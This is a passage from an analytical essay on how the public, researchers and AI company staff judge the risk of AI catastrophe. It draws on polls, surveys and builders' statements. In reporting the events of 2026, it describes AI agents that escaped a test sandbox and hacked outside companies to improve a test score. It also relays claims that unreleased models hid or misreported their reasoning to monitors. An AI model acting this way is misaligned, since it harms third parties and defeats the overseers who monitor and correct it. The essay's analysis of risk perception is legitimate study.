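| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are no less worried than other people about jobs and privacy, so using AI doesn't simply make it seem safer. They do have a better opinion of AI overall and of its effects on education, where many of them have presumably found it helpful. The difference in overall opinion was smaller a few months earlier, when 46 percent of non-users, 47 percent of light users and 34 percent of heavy users expected a negative effect.

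Trying AI does not seem to be enough to change people's minds. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 26 percent of regular users expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 51 percent of people who had used it but did not use it regularly and 62 percent of people who had only seen others use it. Regular use may have reassured people, but those who liked AI were also more likely to keep using it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, so researchers could check whether those who started using AI between the surveys became less negative.

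Americans have not become more positive about AI as more of them have used it. According to YouGov polls, the share who use AI tools at least occasionally rose from 51 percent in March 2024 to 59 percent that December and 65 percent in April 2026. Between the last two polls, Americans' opinion of AI's effects on society grew worse. Using AI could have reassured people while news and politics worried them more, but any reassuring effect can't have been very large.

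None of these breakdowns concerns extinction, and everyday use would be a poor guide to it anyway. Suppose each use of an AI system carried a risk p of disaster. The chance of n uses without a disaster would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives a rough upper limit on the risk that fits the record:

p ≈ 3/n

Someone who has used a chatbot 1,000 times without disaster can be fairly confident that the risk per use is below 0.3 percent. But that estimate applies to future systems only if they resemble the ones that person has used. An AI able to take control from humanity would be far more capable than the chatbots people have used, so their good record is weak evidence that it would be safe.

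### People who say they know about AI

Americans who say they know a lot about AI appear to be more worried about extinction than others. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults that began in late November 2024, 36 percent were concerned. Among the 12 percent who said they knew "a great deal" about AI, 49 percent were concerned. That group contained only about 130 people, so its margin of error is roughly 10 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

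Part of the gap may arise because people who know little about a subject are more likely to answer "not sure". If 18 percent of all adults were unsure, as in April 2026, and nobody in the knowledgeable group was, excluding unsure respondents would shrink the gap from 13 points to about 5.

The same problem affects a comparison by occupation. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) covers a poll of 2,177 adults that ended on 1 March, in which 16 percent had at some time worked in the technology industry. Of this group, 43 percent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all adults. But about 6 percent of the group had no opinion, compared with 14 percent of all adults. Among those with an opinion, the order reverses: 46 percent of people with technology experience were concerned, compared with 48 percent of all adults. Both differences are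 small enough to be due to chance. Also, most people who have worked in technology have never built an AI model, and the question did not mention AI.

*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found no link between knowledge and concern. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Their average concern had a correlation of only −0.06 with how much they said they knew about AI, too weak to distinguish from chance. Only 10 participants called themselves experts, so experts could still differ from everyone else. Most of the issues were everyday harms, so concern about extinction could follow a different pattern.

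These polls do not suggest that better-informed people are less afraid. But the polls rely on self-reported knowledge, and someone who has read many alarming articles might claim to know as much as someone who has studied computer science.

### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured technical knowledge separately from knowledge of AI safety. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. They said how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to five of the statements. In the survey, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical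 research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
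| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Very few safety researchers took part. Field's percentages for each occupation match a total of 86 people, including 8 safety researchers. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge that also supported Field's work, so they are not a random sample of their profession. The industry averages appear to come from 14 people, too few to show that industry staff are less worried than academics.

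Field identifies two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that it would have no goals of its own, that people could turn it off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. These correlations don't show that researchers form two separate camps, because they would also appear if most researchers were somewhere in between. Seventy-seven percent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth held a belief from each cluster.

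The researchers who knew fewer safety concepts were less concerned. One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 percent had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. Because some of that 63 percent had heard of it, the total who had was more than 37 percent.

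Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so differences in one account for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Even this weak relation could come mostly from the few safety researchers. When a small group differs from everyone else on two measures, that difference alone produces a correlation of

r = f(1 − f) × d₁ × d₂ / (s₁ × s₂)

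Here f is the group's share of the sample, d₁ and d₂ are the differences between its averages and everyone else's, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two measures. Safety researchers made up about 8 percent of the sample. Their average on whether risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's, and the standard deviation of that measure was 1.19. Suppose they were also 2 points more familiar with instrumental convergence, on a scale from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The formula then gives about −0.16, even if familiarity made no difference among the other researchers.

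By contrast, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning, especially difficult concepts such as Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. This could mean that technical understanding reduces concern, or that some safety researchers come from other fields. The concepts were also mostly textbook material, which people can know well without understanding how a large language model behaves.

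Some participants' comments suggest why technical knowledge might be reassuring. One wrote that today's language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. Someone who knows current systems well may judge future AI by them, while safety researchers more often think about systems that do not exist yet. The safety researchers were also more likely to think existing methods can produce AGI. Field conducted the survey before AI's mathematical results of 2026, so the other groups may now doubt this less.

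### Why knowledge and concern go together

Field suggests that researchers may be sceptical because they don't know the arguments, not because they reject them. In that case, teaching them about AI safety should make them more concerned. But worrying about AI could also lead people to read more about it. Or knowing terms such as "instrumental convergence" may mainly show which community someone belongs to, because people pick up a community's vocabulary along with its opinions.

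The answers about self-preservation partly support the last explanation. Fifty-one percent of participants agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so many had accepted much of the idea without knowing the term. Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than the others did. The groups differed far more about whether people could turn off an AI that behaved badly, so knowing the term seems to matter less than whether someone expects humans to stay in control.

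Field also ran an experiment that bears on whether knowledge produces concern. Participants rated the statements again after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. The texts included a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of AI systems with the wrong goals, Bill Joy's warning about powerful technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The comparison text was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

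The result does not support the idea that knowledge produces concern, but it is only weak evidence against it. Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per text, so a comparison of final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to learn much about AI safety. However, some of the criticisms suggest disagreement rather than ignorance. One participant objected that trends are no guide to the future, and another dismissed a text as dramatic storytelling without evidence.

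The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration is better evidence, because its sceptics barely changed their estimates after weeks of studying the arguments. They may have been unusually hard to persuade, but lack of knowledge can't explain why they remained sceptical.

### A talk at Harvard

People who are new to the subject seem easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

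Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. They answered a version of ESPAI's question about extinction or disempowerment that added the assumption that AI companies proceeded largely without outside interference. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent, or from 50 to 70 percent using midpoints. The median makes the change look larger than it was, since the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent and 61 percent of participants did not change their answer.

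| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before. Kestin and Soares suggest the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of them changed their answers.

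Newcomers should change their minds more if the arguments contain real information, because people who already know an argument have no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers were easier to sway or felt more pressure to agree with the speaker. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour on the subject. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to show whether the changes lasted.

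Another weakness is that the survey asked participants only after the event how much they had known beforehand. Someone who heard several surprising arguments might have decided that they had known little, and someone who heard nothing new might have claimed to have known a lot. This could produce some of the relation between familiarity and change even if newcomers were no easier to persuade.

Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. This seems to count against the idea that knowledge produces concern, but the participants had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and such selection can hide a relation that exists in the wider population. Newcomers who weren't worried probably stayed at home, while some well-informed people may have come to hear a view they rejected. Selection also explains much of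 why the starting median was ten times ESPAI's 5 percent. Before the talk, 93 percent of participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

The high starting estimates among newcomers also show that concern can come before detailed knowledge and lead people to seek it out. Researchers could test this better by following people who are not already interested in AI and recording their beliefs before and after they study the arguments.

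### What experts do not understand either

The unknown factor should affect experts less than the public if experts understand the hazard. Nuclear engineers know why a reactor produces heat and how its control rods slow the reaction. AI developers know how they train a model, but they can't fully explain what the trained model does. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody writes out the procedure the model ends up following. Developers may have tested models that outsiders haven't seen, but they can observe how a model behaves in a test without knowing why.

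An AI catastrophe therefore has several traits of the unknown factor, even for experts. It would be new, scientists do not fully understand the systems that would cause it, and warning signs might be hard to observe. This doesn't show that the unknown factor has raised experts' estimates. Even among the public, Hussain and colleagues found no clear sign of a separate unknown factor.

Taking this lack of understanding into account is not necessarily a bias either. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding how they work, but they knew from millions of operations how often patients died. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that surpass people at everything, so someone who can't explain how such a system works has good reason to be uncertain.

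Limited understanding of how AI systems work should pull extreme estimates towards the middle, because it makes near certainty that the systems will escape control as hard to justify as near certainty that they won't. Field contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A very low estimate could still rest on other grounds, such as a belief that AI capable of escaping control is impossible or that people would stop using it in time.

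## Affiliation and the builders who report high risk

Several leaders and employees of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, compared with a median of 5 percent among AI researchers. Research on affiliation bias has found that people who work in an industry usually judge its products to be safer than outsiders do, so one would expect these estimates to be lower. Sceptics reply that alarm is good for business. That may have influenced what some executives say in public, but it doesn't easily explain why an employee would resign, or why academics with nothing to sell also worry. Most builders who give high estimates are probably sincere, though they could still be wrong.

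### How industry toxicologists judge chemicals

The standard example of affiliation bias is *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992), a survey of 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than academic and government toxicologists did. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* found a similar difference between industrial and academic toxicologists in Britain. *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that the technical judgments of toxicologists in Canada were associated with their affiliation, gender and worldview.

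The American survey also gives a hint of how the bias works. According to an abridged version by the same team, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, industrial toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests predict effects on people. But when a test found evidence that a chemical causes cancer, they tended to be less confident that the result applied to humans. This combination of views suits a chemical company best, though someone could hold both consistently, for instance by thinking that animal tests give many false alarms and few false reassurances.

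Neil and colleagues call this bias "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". When evidence leaves room for judgment, people's interests and surroundings can influence their conclusions. The evidence on AI catastrophe leaves far more room for judgment than animal tests do, so affiliation should influence estimates of it at least as much. The abridged version doesn't report the size of the difference between the groups, so it supports a prediction only about the direction of the effect.

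The survey also can't show whether working in industry changed people's minds or whether people who already thought chemicals were safe took jobs there. For chemicals, both processes would lower the average perceived risk among industry employees. For AI they may not, because some AI companies have recruited people who think AI is dangerous.

### What builders have said

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement included no probability, but several builders have since given one or described how large they think the risk is. In the table, the views of Elon Musk and Sundar Pichai come from Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025), and Dario Amodei's come from Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our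 lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun.

| Builder | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | By June 2025 | AI destroys the world | Up to 20% |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | By June 2025 | "p(doom) scenarios" | "Actually pretty high" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
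| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Reported September 2026 | "Doom" | Far less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

These estimates do not all concern the same outcome. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, but some people use it for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Amodei gave his 25 percent in answer to a question about p(doom), but his wording could include outcomes much less severe than extinction. He has also given a range of 10 to 25 percent, so the table shows his upper figure. Pichai called himself an optimist despite the high underlying risk, because he expected humanity to rally as the danger grew.

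Hubinger's estimate is the most exact and the furthest from those of other experts. LEAP's experts gave a 2 percent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger judged a much worse outcome to be at least five times as likely, in less than half the time.

Hubinger was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc, he did not call their safety work fake but thought it inadequate under the pressure they face. Hubinger agreed with him and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Paul Christiano, an early researcher on training AI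 with human feedback, then said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Six weeks earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. It warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing that development. One count gives 1,171 signatures, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes 1,324. The letter's statement doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could reasonably sign it.

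The most recent evidence comes from more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed their company's most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. A model can be too dangerous to release because it would help criminals break into computers, so these fears are not all about catastrophe.

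LeCun is the clearest exception among prominent builders. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, and he considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess. Affiliation bias would predict his low estimate, though he may also have good technical reasons for it. Views differ even among senior scientists who have worked at Meta. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July letter and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

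All of these people chose to speak, and frightening numbers make better headlines than reassuring ones. Staff who think the danger is negligible have little reason to say so in public, particularly if their chief executive disagrees. The signatures can't be converted into a share of staff either, because it isn't clear whether to count everyone at a company as large as Google or only those who work on AI.

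Finding out how common Hubinger's view is would require an anonymous survey of a random sample of company staff. Neither the letter nor Mills's reporting is one. The closest available survey is ESPAI, in which industry researchers and academics had the same median. However, most of its industry respondents presumably worked outside the few leading companies. Field's few industry respondents leaned towards scepticism.

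### Warnings against the speaker's interest

People usually trust an admission more when it harms the person making it. If a pesticide manufacturer said that its own product was deadly, it would lose customers, so it would be unlikely to say this unless it believed it. In terms of odds,

odds that the speaker believes the warning = earlier odds × P(warning if believed) / P(warning if not believed)

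If a sincere executive would give a warning 60 percent of the time and an insincere one 30 percent of the time, hearing it only doubles the odds that the executive is sincere. The warning is strong evidence that the executive believes it only if an insincere executive would almost never give it.

AI companies differ from the pesticide manufacturer because their warnings mostly concern future systems, not the product on sale. A customer can believe that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone and still subscribe to a chatbot. The warning even implies that the company's technology is powerful. When Hubinger gave his estimate, Anthropic was a few weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

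Investors have not obviously punished caution. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought two weeks too short to matter. Still, the rise suggests that an AI executive's warning harms the company less than a pesticide manufacturer's would.

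Coxon gives some reason to think that executives are still mostly under pressure to understate the risk. In a post quoted by Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". If so, their public statements understate their private fears. This is one former employee's account, but he had worked at both companies, and it fits the expectation that people with a product to sell play down its dangers.

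Some staff who spoke to Mills instead described executives as out of touch with how severe the risks are. If they are right, executives are less worried than their researchers even in private, as affiliation bias predicts for the people with the most responsibility and the most to gain. The two accounts may describe different executives, and neither suggests that executives exaggerate the risks.

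### Companies founded by people who were already worried

Some builders worried about AI before they had a company to promote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, years before founding the company (Amodei, 2026). At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said the founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought such an important technology had to be built well. He also said that AI models are hard to predict and control.

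Anthropic's reputation then attracted similar people. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. In an interview carried by TPT, a Minnesota public television station, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that Coxon had wanted to work at Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and had moved there from OpenAI only a few months before he resigned.

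Recruitment can explain much of Anthropic's unusual level of alarm, but not all of the concern at other companies. If it were the whole explanation, high estimates should be concentrated at Anthropic and rare at companies with a different history. As a rough check, of the first twenty signatories listed on the July letter, eight worked at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and one at Thinking Machines. So senior people at companies with no particular reputation for caution were willing to sign. The organisers presumably put well-known people first, so these numbers don't show how the other signatures were distributed.

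This selection changes how much a builder's estimate adds to what others have already said. Suppose a thousand people join a company because they think AI may kill everyone, and later tell a pollster the same thing. Their answers repeat a judgment they made as outsiders, rather than showing that a thousand people with neutral or favourable views changed their minds after seeing the technology up close. But the original judgment may still be right, and someone who has kept their doubts through ten years of working on a technology has had many chances to drop them.

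### Hype and regulatory capture

The charge that builders have a business reason to frighten people combines two arguments. One is that fear makes their products seem powerful and attracts investors. The other is that fear leads governments to pass rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't, which economists call regulatory capture.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, has made the second argument most prominently. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next. The law would also let the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory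 capture", because such rules impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb and makers of small custom models can't.

The economic argument is sound, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40 percent for a start-up with sales of $50 million. But the argument applies to Amodei's plan only if the law would cover small companies. He describes the plan as legislation for frontier AI, and a law restricted to the few developers of the most capable models would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals. VandeHei and Allen reply instead that small models also pose risks, especially those that people can download and modify. That is an argument for covering small developers, but it doesn't show that they could afford the cost.

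A company trying to capture regulation would probably also ask for legal protection in return. It could want a federal law that stops states from passing stricter ones, and immunity from lawsuits as long as it complies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing against both. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas and says that compliance should not protect companies from liability. His position on liability is the better evidence against a capture motive, because lawsuits tend to target companies with money, whereas a large company hoping to burden small rivals could welcome the added fixed costs of stricter state laws.

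The charge is more convincing on open models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an earlier letter supporting open models and instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open models and was concerned about misuse and authoritarian governments pulling ahead. A crackdown might reduce those risks, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, so Anthropic's support for one is weak evidence of what it believes.

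Sacks has gone further than the charge of capture. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". The resignation would have been a strange way for Anthropic to promote itself, since Coxon accused the company of acting irresponsibly just before its stock market listing.

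If hype explained the warnings, people should become less worried once they no longer profit from them. Coxon did the opposite, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, still gives extinction a 10 to 20 percent chance. Former employees may keep shares, so leaving doesn't remove every financial interest, but publicly accusing the company of recklessness is a poor way to protect their value. Hubinger's post came shortly before the listing, which gives the hype explanation some support. But Amodei had given his range of 10 to 25 percent more than a year earlier, and his work on risk began a decade earlier.

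Hype also can't explain concern outside the companies. Academics in ESPAI, who had no model to sell, gave a median estimate of 5 percent. At most, commercial motives explain why some builders give higher figures.

If an executive's warning about AI is hype, it reveals little about what the executive believes, and a reader should ignore it. But ignoring it doesn't make a low estimate more likely to be right. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent, raised it to 8 percent because of what executives said, and then learned that they had been advertising should return to 3 percent. Going down to 1 percent would require evidence that the companies had privately found the danger to be small.

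### What insiders have seen

Builders may also give high estimates because they know things that outsiders don't. They work with models months before anyone else and see failures that never become public. If this explains their concern, that concern should rise when they get worrying results and be greatest among those with the most access.

The events of 2026 fit the first prediction. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and that society might need AI development to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The open letter appeared a week later. One signatory, Matthew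 Rahtz of Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock" even after three years of testing what AI can do.

Amodei gives similar reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded his legislative proposals. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind over the summer of 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had cooperated against targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

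The people who spoke to Mills also said that unreleased models had become hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Outsiders can't check most of these claims.

But inside evidence can't explain where the high estimates came from. Musk and Amodei had stated theirs by mid-2025, and company leaders had signed the extinction statement in 2023, when, by Amodei's own account, the models were too weak to deceive people significantly. The new evidence seems to have changed Amodei's view of what to do, but he has not published a new probability since, so nobody can tell how much it changed his estimate. The evidence also concerns how fast AI is improving and how it misbehaves now, and insiders have no special knowledge of the further steps from there to human extinction.

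Access doesn't predict very well who is worried either. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group, thinks Amodei is too optimistic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, whereas Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could achieve it.

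Builders' access to inside evidence is therefore a good reason to take recent changes in their views seriously, especially among those who were not alarmed before, but a weaker reason to accept their risk estimates. That access matters less to outsiders as companies publish what they find, because anyone can then judge the incidents directly.

### If someone else would build it anyway

People who really believe AI might kill everyone might still build it, contrary to a common objection, if they think others will build it regardless. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careful company stays out of the field and 25 percent if it takes part, because its safety methods spread to its rivals. Taking part lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, even though the company is helping to build something it considers 25 percent likely to end in disaster. If the company's presence instead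 makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 35 percent, it should stay out. These numbers are invented, but much of the argument over Anthropic is about whether its participation lowers or raises the risk.

The belief is widespread among builders. Coxon said that researchers can see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei counts authoritarian states among the competitors and thinks they must not build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

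Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Companies that see themselves in this position would be expected to refuse to stop alone but support rules that bind everyone, which is roughly what they have done. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies having to prove their safeguards before going further. The same day, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister for a global pact to keep humans in control. Regulatory capture would also lead companies to support binding rules, so this support doesn't show whether they fear a race or want an advantage. Their willingness to accept strict limits on themselves should be better evidence, since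 they would have reason to accept such limits only if they feared a race.

Sacks also has an answer to this, which a headline in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) sums up by saying that the companies "Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down". Competition doesn't rule out slowing down alone, since OpenAI paused its training after the July breach and Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But a company loses much less by pausing for a few weeks than by giving up the race, and Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

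The belief that someone else would build it also suits anyone with a well-paid job in AI, and affiliation may influence this belief more than it influences estimates of the probability of catastrophe. It is just as convenient to believe that one's own company is more careful than its rivals, and that careful work can make the danger small. Amodei holds that "with the right choices" the risks can become very small. Mowshowitz, a blogger who is more worried than Amodei, argues that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei could still be right, but a builder can report a high overall risk and still be biased about the parts of the argument that make continuing seem acceptable.

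### What the warnings cost

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than words, because people who don't believe in the danger have less reason to take them. Suppose 2 percent of sincerely frightened employees resign in public protest in a given year, and 0.1 percent of the others do too. A resignation then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 20, while the executive's warning in the earlier example multiplies them by 2.

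Coxon's resignation is the best single piece of evidence of this kind. He gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry, so he could not expect a rival company to reward him. He did gain attention, with one post viewed over 24 million times. But his resignation shows only what one person believes. Most worried employees have stayed, perhaps because they expect to do more good inside, are well paid, or are less worried than their public comments suggest.

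Signing the July letter was much less risky. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's own statement that the world may need to slow the pace of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive both signed the letter. Employees of these companies who signed were agreeing with their bosses, and a few may have found signing easier than explaining why they hadn't. The staff who spoke to Mills took a greater risk by revealing internal disputes, though anonymity reduced it.

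Delays cost a company money and may make it lose its lead. Anthropic pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. A company spokesperson told Mills that a recent pretraining delay was meant to allow for more security. A company could delay for that reason just because it fears theft, so the delay isn't necessarily a sign that executives expect a catastrophe.

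The 14-day waiting period is a weaker signal. Häggström (2026), a critic who wants AI development to stop, dismisses it as hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI is six model generations away from a dangerous level once it begins to improve itself. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would add at most 360 to 540 days, or about one to one and a half years. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, the legal waiting period could provide roughly the time he thinks would help, but the voluntary one could not. A company that fears losing a race would be expected to commit to a shorter wait voluntarily than it proposes for the law, but so would one that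 likes to look responsible while giving up little.

Binding rules are easy to support until a legislature is ready to pass them. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House. Lobbying for or against a strict bill that has a chance of passing would be better evidence of a company's position than any essay. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's record mixed, with some decisions that cost it money in the short term and others that put its commercial interests first.

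### Which way affiliation should move builders' numbers

For researchers and engineers who joined an AI company for the work or the pay, income, colleagues and pride in what they make should all lower their estimates of risk, as they seem to have done for industrial toxicologists. If such a person reports a 10 percent risk, correcting for affiliation would raise the number. The same correction would raise LeCun's low estimate, unless his technical arguments are strong enough to support it without his authority.

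We don't know in which direction affiliation biases the risk estimates of people who joined an AI company because they were worried, which includes many at Anthropic. Their employer's commercial interests should push their estimates down, while recruitment and daily contact with worried colleagues should push them up or keep them high. Nobody has measured either effect. It would help to survey new recruits and ask them again a few years later, especially if the survey also followed those who left.

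Executives' public risk estimates are the hardest to correct for bias. Investors may reward a frightening claim about how powerful AI will become, but customers, regulators and courts may punish an admission of danger. A listed company's lawyers also care about what its executives say. Coxon's account suggests that the pressure to sound moderate is usually stronger, while Sacks assumes that the incentive to alarm usually is. Until there is better evidence, it is sensible to give these estimates little weight and not to adjust them up or down.

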